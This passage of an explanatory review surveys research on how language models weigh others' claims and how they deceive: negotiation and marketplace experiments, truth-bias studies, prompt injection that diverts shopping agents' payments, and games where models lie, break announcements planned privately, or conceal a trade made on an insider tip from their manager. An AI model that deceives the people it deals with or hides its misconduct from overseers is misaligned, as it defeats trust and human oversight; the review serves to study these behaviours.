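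In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately after the pair reached a deal, then proposed a revised agreement that took effect only if both accepted. Both accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. The proposals left the price unchanged in 73 pairs and mostly added details that few of the original agreements contained, such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer. Participants who had GPT-4.1 as an intermediary rated their satisfaction at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 for those without it.

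Earlier negotiation software was much less successful than GPT-4.1. In one study that Yang and Nyarko describe, 163 pairs had reached a deal that could have been better for both sides, but only 21 of them improved it. That software required people to renegotiate, while GPT-4.1 wrote the new agreement itself.

Acceptance is weaker evidence of a better deal than a measured payoff would be. The bonus depended on the whole agreement, so participants may have accepted extra terms in the hope of earning more. Pairs without the intermediary also had no interview after their deal, so the added attention alone could have made the other pairs more satisfied.

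### Negotiating with real money

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long experiment called Project Deal. Erdogan and colleagues report that about seventy people told Claude agents what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices, then left them to negotiate. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, and the participants handed over the actual goods. Liang and Xu report that agents running on more capable Claude models sold for more and bought for less. They found the same advantage when two OpenAI models negotiated with each other, but when the models came from different companies, the more capable one did not always get the larger share.

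## Judging claims from someone who may want to mislead

Suppose someone accuses a player of cheating, and you put the chance of guilt at 1/2. The player denies it. Innocent players always deny such a charge, and guilty ones deny it nine times in ten, so by Bayes' rule

P(guilty after a denial) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47.

A player's denial of guilt barely changes your belief, because you would probably have heard it either way. A claim is stronger evidence if people would seldom make it when it was false. Suppose the chance of guilt starts at 0.5. If half of innocent players would name a witness you can question, but only one guilty player in twenty would risk it, then naming a witness lowers that chance to 0.09.

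If you assume that half of guilty players confess, a denial lowers your estimate of guilt to 1/3, which is too trusting. Treating the denial as a sign of guilt would be too suspicious, because innocent players deny at least as often as guilty ones. An experiment needs both true and false claims to measure both errors.

To judge how likely a false claim is, a listener has to consider what the speaker would gain from it. A mechanic who earns $40 from replacing a part and $20 from cleaning it has a reason to recommend the replacement, while one who earns $20 either way does not. A customer who knows the mechanic's costs can work out these profits from the prices. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), language models playing customers pushed for low prices instead of reasoning this way. Low prices limit the damage a dishonest expert can do but do not help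 to identify one.

### Believing by default

People are poor at detecting lies. In a 2006 review, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people tell lies from truths with about 54% accuracy on average, compared with 50% for guessing. People also tend to believe what they hear. Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, found that people judged 59 to 64% of statements to be true, a share called truth bias. If half the statements are lies, it should be 50%.

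Communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory says that people assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. The theory holds that this is usually sensible because most information is accurate enough, as Levine writes in *Automated Trust* (2026). Suppose that 95 of every 100 statements are honest. Someone who believes all of them will be right 95 times. Someone who judges each statement with 54% accuracy will be right about 54 times, catching about three of the five lies but rejecting about 44 honest statements.

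The argument for believing claims by default depends on lies being rare, and an adversary can change that. A seller who learns that a buyer believes every description has a reason to exaggerate all of them. In *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), five models traded second-hand goods in a simulated marketplace. Under ordinary instructions, the models tried to overstate an item's condition nine times in total. When instructed to exploit other traders, they tried 1,056 times. Nearly all of this increase came from GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. Believing item descriptions by default would have worked well in the first market and badly in the second, and a buyer could not see which instructions a seller had received.

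### Truth bias in models

Early chatbots were more trusting than people. Markowitz and Hancock found truth biases of 67 to 99% in models that included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, tested newer models on 200 hotel reviews, half genuine and half fake. They compared a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one from each of three companies, using three prompts. On average, the reasoning models judged 59% of reviews truthful, and the non-reasoning models judged 71% truthful.

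Truth bias alone does not show how well a model tells truthful reviews from deceptive ones. The table shows results for a prompt warning that the text might be deceptive. Some figures are calculated from the published accuracy and truth bias.

| Model | Reasoning | Genuine reviews believed | Fake reviews caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | 74% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 98% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 38.5% | 80.5% |
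| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | 74% | 43% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 80% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 54% | 47% |

If a model ignored the text, its accuracy on genuine reviews and its accuracy on fake ones would add up to about 100%. By that standard, V3 was guessing. GPT-4.1 was far too trusting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was too suspicious and rejected most of the genuine reviews, so its low truth bias is not a sign of good judgement. R1 believed more reviews than V3 did but was also better at telling genuine reviews from fake ones. Across the three prompts, the reasoning model was more accurate in eight of the nine comparisons, though only three of the differences were statistically significant.

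Barkett and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are still more truth-biased than people. But the models' average truth bias of 59% is at the bottom of the range that Markowitz and Hancock found for people, and o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged less. The test is also narrow, because the models had only the wording of each review, with no information about who wrote it or why. They may also have seen the reviews in training.

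Other material can produce the opposite bias. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash judge people's truths and lies in 12 studies. Its best accuracy was 57.7%, for statements about feelings towards friends. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*, the model was generally less accurate than people and more inclined to judge statements as lies.

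Models' explanations suggest one reason for such errors. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), a Mistral model's explanations seldom addressed whether the writer intended to deceive and mostly assessed whether the text was factually plausible. When the model wrongly accepted a lie, it often cited the writer's honest tone or coherent story, though liars can also sound sincere. When it wrongly rejected an honest text, it often cited factual errors, which honest people can also make.

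### Evidence and testimony in court

A court hears from two sides that each want a particular verdict. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* simulates this with records from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. Gemini 2.5 Pro split the trials into pieces of evidence and rated how strongly each supported guilt. Other models then took the court's role, receiving the evidence in three rounds and reporting their beliefs. The evidence most favourable to conviction came first in one condition and last in the other.

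The researchers calculated approximate posteriors for trials in which the pieces of evidence were roughly independent. The larger models' beliefs correlated moderately with these posteriors, while the smaller models' beliefs were more scattered. The order of the evidence also affected the models' beliefs.

This comparison can reveal whether a court convicts too readily or too reluctantly for the evidence it has seen. It can't show whether a model would be suspicious of a prosecutor who leaves evidence out, because the court eventually saw all the evidence, in an order set by a fixed rule. A real judge who heard only three weak witnesses would wonder why the prosecutor had no better ones.

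Witnesses can also mislead through their choice of words. In one American murder trial, a prosecutor asked an expert witness how many states and how many courts had refused to accept him as an expert. He replied that no state had. When the prosecutor asked again about courts, he admitted that one had rejected a line of evidence that would have relied on his testimony. A witness with a clean record could have answered "none" to both parts, so his silence about courts was evidence that his record was not clean.

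Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026), in *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, collected 3,325 questions and answers from the cross-examinations in three trials. People rated how much the answers in a subset helped or harmed the witness's side, and the researchers compared these ratings with models' ratings. Larger models agreed with people more closely, but reasoning models often did worse, particularly at recognising answers that harmed the witness. Reasoning models tended to mistake a witness's attempt to limit the damage for the overall effect of the answer, and had trouble with witnesses who contradicted themselves.

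GPT-4o made a different mistake in a case involving a flight attendant. When a lawyer asked her about falsifying a report, she deflected by saying that a colleague had once "corrected" one. GPT-4o identified the evasion but concluded that it hurt her, while the researchers judged that it helped her escape the charge. The model may have treated evasive answers as necessarily bad ones.

These results do not contradict the hotel review results, because the tasks differ. Zheng and colleagues measured how well models judge an answer's effect, not whether the models believe it. An evasive answer can help a witness with a jury even if a careful listener would trust her less. The study therefore can't show whether the models were too trusting or too suspicious.

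### Giving way to the user

Models also judge claims from their own users. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user more than the evidence warrants, is difficult to measure because a user's opinion can itself be evidence. If a user tells a model that they expect a negotiation to fail, they may have information the model lacks, and the model may be right to raise its estimate of the chance of failure.

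Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separate the two effects by changing who holds the opinion. They asked models for probabilities in three kinds of task, such as predicting how a conversation would end or judging whether an action was moral. The prompt gave no opinion, a named stranger's opinion, or the same opinion as the user's. If a model moved further towards the opinion when it was the user's than when it was the stranger's, they counted the difference as sycophancy. The table shows average changes in log-odds for models that gave a single direct estimate.

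| Model | Change after a stranger's opinion | Extra change if the opinion is the user's | Effect of the extra change on a probability of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.52 |

Every model gave the user's opinion more weight than the stranger's, but the difference was very small for GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of the extra weight may be reasonable, since a user may know more about a situation than an unidentified stranger does.

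The researchers also calculated what each model should have believed from its own stated prior and likelihoods. This second measure can show whether a model moved too far towards an outcome or not far enough. Adding the user's opinion usually increased the error when a model had already moved too far and reduced it when the model had moved too little. A model that had moved too little could therefore get closer to the right answer simply by agreeing with the user. But the calculation leaves out the user's opinion, so a model that gave some weight to a well-informed user's opinion could score worse for doing so.

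Atwell and colleagues then trained the smallest Llama model on those of its own answers that best fitted Bayes' rule. The model mostly learned to defer to strangers as well as users. The extra weight it gave to a user's opinion over a stranger's fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the weight it gave to a stranger's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66. The total effect of a user's opinion, compared with no opinion, therefore fell only from 1.16 to 0.78.

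A real expert deserves extra weight, but anyone can claim to be one in a prompt. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models deferred more when a prompt cited an authority than when it gave the user's own view, and more on subjective questions than on objective ones. Reasoning reduced this deference, but models that changed their answer while reasoning rarely wrote that they were correcting a bias.

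### Training a detector

Catching a liar may require reasoning about what the liar wants the listener to believe. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to teach this reasoning to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They used a simplified version of Avalon, a game in which two "evil" players secretly sabotage missions and three "good" players try to identify them.

The training data came from 250 games. A program set up the games, and language models wrote the conversation. Most of the 5,000 statements carried one of 37 labels for the speaker's tactic, such as sharing evidence, cherry-picking or making a counter-accusation. After each round, one good player acted as investigator and wrote two explanations of every other player's behaviour, one assuming the player was good and the other assuming the player was evil. This resembles comparing likelihoods in Bayes' rule, although the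 explanations contained no probabilities. The investigator then rated its suspicion of each player and described what that player believed. For strong suspects, it also described what they wanted others to believe.

The researchers tested the trained models on 25 new games of the same kind. The best one named both evil players, and nobody else, in 18 games, as did Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 16 games, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 12. The untrained Qwen model succeeded in 6 or 12, depending on the prompt. With so few games, the differences between the leading models could easily be luck.

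In 20 games between people, the best model's success rate was 35%. The untrained model scored 40% with one prompt and 20% with the other. Training improved the accusations made during the games, mainly because the models identified more of the evil players. The human games also had an extra player and special roles, so the drop from 72% to 35% can't be attributed to realism alone. But GPT-5.2 wrote most of the lies in the training data after being given each speaker's role and tactic. A detector may have learned how GPT-5.2 writes when playing a liar, which is less useful against people.

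One score requires a model to name exactly the two evil players, so it penalises accusing an innocent player as well as missing an evil one. The other score, F1, gives partial credit to a model that names both evil players and an innocent one. Some of the training rewarded F1, and some of the resulting models accused too many players. Saad and colleagues have not tested whether the skill carries over to deception outside Avalon.

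### False claims aimed at buying agents

A shopping agent reads descriptions written by businesses that are trying to sell to it. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested whether false descriptions sway these agents. Agents looked for a restaurant or a building contractor for simulated customers. Some businesses advertised fake awards or fake reviews, or warned of food poisoning at their competitors. Others used prompt injection, which means hiding text that looks like an instruction to the agent.

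Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although a strong prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often diverted all of their payments to the manipulative business. Fake awards and reviews also increased payments from GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

This experiment measures only excessive trust. An agent that avoided every restaurant advertising an award would appear to resist manipulation, even if it missed restaurants with real awards. The credulity scale that Miceli-Barone and colleagues used for price bargaining could capture both too much trust and too little, since its lowest score meant ignoring the other side's claims altogether.

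*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a market in which twelve buyers could bid for used cars from twelve sellers over 50 rounds. One dishonest agent controlled some of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. When buyers' votes ruined one of these sellers' reputations, the agent replaced that seller with a new one whose approval rating started at 80%. The study recorded both purchases of falsely advertised cars and refusals to buy.

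Refusing to buy can be the right choice when the seller may be lying. Suppose a car is worth $50,000 to a buyer in mint condition and $5,000 in poor condition. If a seller asks $45,000 for a car described as mint, the buyer gains $5,000 if the description is true and loses $40,000 if it is false. The buyer should therefore accept only if the probability that the description is true is above 8/9.

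The buyers were Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. When three of the twelve sellers were fraudulent, those sellers took less than 5% of revenue. When nine were fraudulent, they took 10 to 17%, and bids per round fell from about ten to six. There were also fewer honest sellers, so the drop in bids doesn't show that buyers had become too suspicious.

There is better evidence that the Gemini buyers were too trusting. When half the sellers were fraudulent, they lost a lot of money on average, even though honest sellers had almost perfect ratings and fraudulent ones typically had ratings of 40 to 50%. The researchers then told the buyers to check whether the price, description and reputation were consistent. Fraudulent sellers' share of revenue fell by about 30%, and the buyers nearly broke even while buying about as often as before. They apparently already had the information they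 needed but had not fully used it.

However, a completed purchase doesn't always reflect poor judgement by the buyer. In the marketplace that Wang, Shi and colleagues built, under ordinary instructions, 15% of the tested sellers' agreed deals went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had stated. When sellers were instructed to exploit others, the figure rose to 33%, and it reached 55% for GPT-5.4. The buyers had inspected the item first in 356 of those 370 deals, but the simulated inspection only returned the quality stored with the seller's listing, so it could not expose a false description.

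The researchers then recalculated the results as if every inspection had revealed the problem and the buyer had refused the item. The instructions to exploit others had originally raised sellers' average earnings from $20 to $33 a week, but after the recalculation, earnings rose only from $17.65 to $18.18.

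## Lying and breaking promises for gain

A seller who advertises a rusty car as sound may be lying, or may not have looked underneath. The buyer loses the same amount either way, so a record of bad purchases can't show how often sellers lie. Researchers have to define lying before they can measure it, and their definitions differ on some common cases.

### Four definitions and some hard cases

A lie is a statement that the speaker thinks is false and wants the hearer to believe. A man who invents an offer of 1,200 for his car has lied even if the buyer doesn't believe him, and even if a real offer of 1,200 is already on its way without his knowledge. Deception, in the ordinary sense, means intentionally causing someone to believe something false. It has to succeed, but it doesn't require a statement. The man would deceive the buyer if he parked the car so that a hedge hid the rust and the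 buyer concluded there was none.

Researchers disagree about whether language models have intentions. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, therefore borrow a definition of deception from research on animals. A signal is deceptive if its usual meaning is false and the sender benefits when the receiver responds to that meaning. An angler fish's lure is deceptive whether or not the fish intends anything. By this standard, a model's message is deceptive if it contradicts information the model has, and if a hearer who believed it and acted on it would help the model do what its prompt asks.

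*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines a promise as a commitment under which one party owes another an action, once some condition holds and within some period, unless released. Breaking a promise means failing to perform the action without having been released, which requires neither an intention to mislead nor a false belief.

| Case | Lie | Intentional deception | Deception by effect | Broken promise |
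|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Several people have written to me about the car", when all of them wrote to decline | No | Yes, if the buyer infers interest | Yes | No |
| An invented offer that the buyer doesn't believe | Yes | No, only an attempt | Only if the test assumes a trusting buyer | No |
| A poker bet with the Jack | No | Yes, if it works | Depends on what the opponent expects | No |
| A sincere promise to keep the car until Friday, then a change of mind and a sale on Thursday | No | No | No | Yes |

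Bluffing is the least clear case, because it is part of the game and a poker program can do it without intending to mislead anyone. In the equilibrium of three-card poker, an opponent who holds the Queen and sees a bet should think there is a 1/4 chance that the bettor has the Jack and is bluffing, and one in four of these bets does come from a Jack. The opponent will be wrong about some hands, but the bluffs don't bias their beliefs on average. If the opponent thinks the bettor never bluffs, however, every bet with a Jack gives them a false belief.

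When a seller promises to wait until Friday but sells sooner, researchers who see only the promise and the sale can't tell whether the seller never meant to wait or had a change of mind. To find out, they need a record of the seller's plan from before the promise.

A chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it can't keep a promise to "remind you tomorrow". Tang and colleagues call this an empty commitment, because the promise was impossible when the chatbot made it. They sent 293 requests for later action to four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, without giving the models tools or a description of how they ran. In 45.9% of responses, the models promised something impossible or claimed to have already done it. The rate for GPT-6.1 Sol was 4.4%. These replies leave the user with a false belief, but the models may produce them because they lack information about their own setup.

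Models also misjudge whether they have been released from a promise. In group chats studied in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), three models failed in 31% to 64% of runs to keep promises that nobody had cancelled. Some of these failures occurred because the request left out the text to be posted, so the models asked for it instead of posting. Two smaller models more often made the opposite mistake, carrying out a promise in 53% and 67% of runs after the person it was owed to, or that person's delegate, had released them.

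### People's reluctance to lie

*Deception* (Gneezy, 2005) tested the standard economic assumption that people lie whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. One player knew how much each of two options would pay, and advised a second player on which would earn them more. The first player could earn more by lying. Many told the truth anyway, and players were less willing to lie when the lie would cost the other player more.

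In later experiments, people rolled a die in private and were paid according to the number they reported, so no individual liar could be caught. Because honest players would report each number equally often, researchers could estimate from the totals how much people lied. In one experiment, about 39% of people were fully honest and about 20% lied as much as possible. Others lied partly, claiming a better roll than they had but not the best one.

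Promises make people more reluctant to lie. In *The Aversion to Lying* (2009), sellers who knew their own skill could send written messages to buyers. They were more reluctant to lie when the lie was bigger and when the promise was stronger. Sellers who wrote their own messages lied less than those who chose from prepared ones. One possible reason is that sellers feel guilty about disappointing expectations they have created.

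### When a false message helps

Early studies of models often used a single scenario. In a 2023 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 played a stock trader under pressure to make money. It traded on an insider tip and then hid the reason for the trade from its manager. This showed that a model could conceal its own misconduct, but one scenario is little evidence of when models will do so.

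Taylor and Bergen replaced the story with simple games in which they could vary what a model could gain by sending a false message. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and several small reasoning models, and never told them to deceive. In the main game, each player had two options and only one player could win. The model chose first, then wrote a message to its opponent before the opponent chose. In a comparison condition, the opponent chose before the model wrote, so the model could gain nothing from a false message.

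All the models misstated their actions in at least some conditions. Eleven of them did so significantly more often when the message could still influence the opponent. This difference is better evidence of deception than the total number of false messages, some of which may have been mistakes. A reminder that lying is morally wrong reduced false messages in eight models and eliminated them in GPT-4 Turbo.

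Even the most deceptive models misstated their action only about half the time. With two options, a message that is false half the time carries no information, so it couldn't mislead an opponent who knew the rate. These messages count as deceptive only because the definition of deception is based on a hearer who trusts them.

The contrast was weaker between the competitive game and a cooperative one, in which both players could win. Only four models misstated their actions significantly more often in the competitive game. In the cooperative game, models often announced the option that required trust and then chose the safe one.

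### Announcements that models did not make

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) reports how often nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, publicly announced one action and then took another. The models played six games. In one, diners split a bill equally, which tempts everyone to order the expensive dish. In another, three to five people each catch up to five fish, and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds three fish per person. The other four involve paying into a shared pool, volunteering for a burdensome task, working on a project that depends on the least effort anyone makes, and visiting a bar that is fun only when fewer than half the players go.

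Each prompt listed the actions that the model and the others had announced, followed by a question about what the model would actually do. On average, the models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The researchers sorted the departures by who gained and who lost, assuming everyone else acted as announced. The last column shows how often models made each kind of departure when it was available.

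| Effect on the model | Effect on the group | Label | How often models did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | No harm | Win-win | 72.9% |
| Gain | Harm | Selfish | 38.4% |
| No gain | Benefit | Altruistic | 27.7% |
| No gain | No benefit | Sabotaging | 19.3% |

Shi and colleagues call all of these lies, but the other people involved would welcome some of them. Suppose you announce that you will catch two fish, and two other people announce four each. If you keep your word, the total is ten and everyone gets nothing, but if you catch only one, you get one fish and the others get four each.

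The overall rate is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Three of the games have two possible actions and three have six, and the researchers tested every combination of announcements. A model that paid no attention to its own announcement would therefore depart from it in half the scenarios in the first three games and in five sixths of them in the others. Its average would be

½ × (1/2 + 5/6) = 2/3.

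GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7% at every group size, which matches this calculation. The average of 56.6% is lower, so the announcements had some influence on the models as a group.

The models' explanations suggest the same. GPT-5.1 rated the explanations for 20,428 departures from an announcement on a scale of awareness. Half of them didn't mention the announcement, and another 4% mentioned it without acknowledging the departure. GPT-5-mini didn't mention it in 83% of its explanations. Only 16% of all explanations received one of the two highest ratings, for openly describing the departure as deception or reasoning about it strategically. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models mostly maximised their payoffs without reflecting on their promises. But the prompt asked for "brief reasoning", and a model may leave out something it has considered. In one published example, Qwen3-30B ends its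 explanation by recommending that it keep its word and catch no fish, but its recorded catch is five.

A more basic objection is that the models never promised anything. The researchers wrote the announcements, then told each model in its prompt that it had made one and should maximise its outcome. A person may feel no duty to keep a promise that a stranger wrote in their name. Shi and colleagues reply that assigning the announcements gave every model the same opportunities and separated the choice of what to announce from the choice of whether to follow it. They add that models that break assigned commitments would probably also break their own.

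The first part of this reply justifies the comparison between models. The second part doesn't follow, because an agent could ignore promises assigned to it and still keep the ones it makes itself. People lie less in messages they write themselves, which suggests that assigned announcements could overstate how often models break their word.

### Announcements of their own

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), by some of the same researchers, tested this by having GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick play the same six games in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, a model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement after seeing any earlier ones, and then chose its action. The plan makes it possible to tell whether a model that broke its word never meant to keep it or changed its mind after the announcement.

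When each group contained copies of one model, the rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (least effort) | 96.7% (shared bill) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% (least effort) | 61.9% (volunteering) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (fishing) | 98.6% (bar) |

Models therefore break announcements they wrote themselves. Where the rates were highest, more than 90% of the departures were already in the private plan, so most of the broken announcements were insincere from the start. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteering game, where only 4.5% of its departures were in the plan. It seems to have changed its choice after reading the other announcements.

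The prompts may have encouraged insincerity, because they asked for the intended action and the planned announcement separately and later stressed that the "ACTUAL" choice was private. The models also wrote their plans on request, and these plans may not reflect how they reached their decisions.

Models that broke their announcements at similar rates could produce different payoffs. In the shared-bill game, GPT-5.2 usually chose the expensive dish, and every player earned 2.00 per round. Llama broke its announcements just as often, but it announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. This harmed nobody, and each player earned 2.99.

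Some models became more truthful without becoming more cooperative. In groups that mixed GPT-5.2 and Claude, both models at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they still ordered the expensive dish but announced it truthfully.

Llama did badly in mixed groups because it tended to act as if other models' announcements were sincere. When a single Llama agent played with four Claude agents and announced first, it earned 0.02 per round, while each Claude agent earned 2.62. The gap persisted for all ten rounds. Llama did slightly worse when it announced last, after seeing all the other announcements.

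### Signals in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each player publicly signaled what it would do and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the signal.

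The models' actions matched their signals about 70% of the time overall, with Claude and GPT-5.2 at 72–75% and Gemini at 50%. Payne argues that Claude built trust when the stakes were low and exploited it later. Claude's signals matched 84% of its low-level actions, but it acted more aggressively than it had signalled in 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones.

Grouping the results by action produces part of this pattern. The scale has few signals harsher than an action near the top and few milder than one near the bottom, so even a player whose signals and actions differed at random would tend to act more harshly than it signaled at the top and more mildly at the bottom. The grouping doesn't explain why mismatches were so much more common at the higher levels, but their frequency at high stakes doesn't prove that the earlier honesty was part of a plan.

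GPT-5.2's most dramatic surprise followed a truthful signal. In a game with a deadline, it had often threatened more than it carried out, so Gemini had learned to discount its threats. Near the end, GPT-5.2 signalled a large nuclear campaign and chose exactly that, while Gemini expected only a conventional attack. A random accident built into the simulation then turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war.

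Because there were so few games, the differences between models may depend on the scenarios. Against other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline but six of its eight games with one. The prompts also gave the leaders personalities and described one as unpredictable, so some of the erratic signalling may come from the assigned role.

### Two weaker pieces of evidence

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had 20 copies of GPT-5-mini manage industry, armies and a shared stock of natural resources for up to 40 turns. In most of the main runs, agents could declare whom they would attack on the next turn, if anyone. 44% of declarations were false when the prompt didn't give permission to lie, and 65% were false when it did. Most false declarations were empty threats or named the wrong target. Agents promised peace and then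 attacked in only 0.4% to 2% of cases.

The count shows that declarations were unreliable, but not that the agents were lying. A turn passed between each declaration and the action, and the researchers didn't record any private plan. An agent that announced one target and attacked another may have switched because the first target had rearmed. The study also used only one model and came out of a week-long workshop. According to its abstract, agents depleted the shared stock less when they were told how much was left, but in the results, agents that started with a large stock preserved 57% of it with this information and 73% without it.

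The online post *So Long Sucker* describes 162 games from January 2026 between Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. To win the four-player game, a player must eventually betray an ally. Gemini often offered to hold other players' chips for safekeeping in an "alliance bank", and later declared the bank closed. The post treats this mainly as misleading others without stating anything false. But Gemini also said it would "donate back" the chips, and keeping them after that would break a promise.

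In 107 cases, a model's private notes contradicted what it told the other players. For example, a model offered a player an alliance while planning in its notes to eliminate that player. These cases are the post's best evidence of lying, because the notes show the plan that the model was hiding. GPT-OSS never used the private notes in 146 games. The post suggests that it was therefore "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speaking without regard to the truth, but a model can keep track of the truth without writing it in optional notes.

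The post also concludes that deception increases with capability, because Gemini won 9% of short games and 90% of long ones. But Gemini's opponents were weak, and the author agreed with a reader that Kimi had trouble keeping track of the game. Another reader pointed out that a game can require betrayal without requiring deception, because players could openly agree on a chance of betrayal.

In 16 games between four copies of Gemini, the alliance bank never appeared, and the copies proposed taking turns instead. The post takes this to mean that Gemini cooperates with equals and exploits weaker players, but it gives no evidence that Gemini recognised its opponents as copies of itself or judged how strong they were.

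## Games with secret roles

In Werewolf, also called Mafia, a few players are secretly werewolves and know who the other werewolves are. The rest, the villagers, know only their own roles. Each night the wolves kill a villager, and each day the survivors talk and then vote to exile a suspect. The villagers win by exiling every wolf, and the wolves win once there are at least as many wolves as villagers.

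Secret-role games require every ability described so far, whereas a poker player can win without speaking and a model that judges hotel reviews never has to lie. The informed minority has to mislead the others with a story that stays consistent over several in-game days. The uninformed majority has to gather evidence, weigh claims, predict votes and share what it knows while the minority listens.

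Related games differ mainly in the evidence they provide. In Among Us, crewmates do tasks around a map while impostors hunt them, so players can compare accounts of who was where. In Secret Hitler, players judge one another by the policies they enact. In Blood on the Clocktower, each player has a role with its own power or handicap, and some of the information players receive is false.

### One vote in a small game

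Suppose five people play Werewolf: one wolf, three ordinary villagers and a seer, who is on the villagers' side and learns one player's role each night. On the first night the wolf kills an ordinary villager. You are also an ordinary villager, so the other three players, Ben, Cara and Dan, are the wolf, the seer and a villager in some order. If the group exiles anyone but the wolf today, the wolf will kill again tonight and win.

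Ben speaks first and says that he is the seer and Cara is the wolf. Cara replies that she is the seer and Ben is lying. Dan says he is a villager. If villagers never pose as the seer, either Ben or Cara is the wolf, and Dan is innocent.

If Ben is the seer, he checked one of four players and happened to pick the wolf, which had a probability of 1/4. If he is the wolf, he chose to pose as the seer, with some probability q, and then picked Cara from three possible targets. Cara would contradict him either way. By Bayes' rule, the odds that Ben is the seer are therefore

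(1/4) / (q/3) = 3 / (4q).

If wolves open with this lie one time in four, the odds are 3 to 1 in Ben's favour. If they do it three times in four, the odds are even, and if they always do it, the odds favour Cara. Ben and Cara will vote against each other, so you also have to convince Dan. In a larger game, a seer who speaks up would also be showing the wolves whom to kill next.

### Schemes in Blood on the Clocktower

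In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) ran 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower between language models, at a cost of about $20,000. In each game, copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team. The evil players know who their teammates are from the start. Their leader, the Demon, kills a player each night, and the good team wins by executing the Demon.

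GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, ranked first. It was about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. Elo, a rating system from chess, converts a lead of d points into an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

which is 92% for a lead of 430. The rating combines games on both teams, so it does not show whether the newer model improved more at lying or at catching liars.

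In one game, GPT-6 Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon, a player named Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil. Harper's teammate Alex had a power that would still help the evil team if he died, so he privately suggested that Harper accuse him, writing "I'm expendable". Harper did so, and the good players executed Alex. A good player whose power reveals the roles of executed players then confirmed that Alex had been evil. Harper became the most trusted player and eliminated the good players one by one until the evil team won.

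The good team was right about Alex but wrong about Harper. A correct accusation is strong evidence of honesty only if evil players seldom expose each other, and the evil team lost little by exposing Alex.

In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Claude Opus 4.6. The good players rightly suspected that Jules was the Demon. One of the good players was the Saint, whose execution would give the evil team an immediate win. An evil player, who would become the Demon if Jules died, joined the calls to execute him. She added that if the game continued after his death, they should execute the Saint next for lying. The Saint called this a fair deal. But the test could not show whether Jules had been the Demon, because the game would continue either if he was innocent or if someone had inherited his role.

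Patel adds that current models are still limited in long-horizon strategy and reasoning. The good teams in the games above showed a narrower weakness, since they did not consider how the evil players could have produced the same evidence.

### Older models in Secret Hitler

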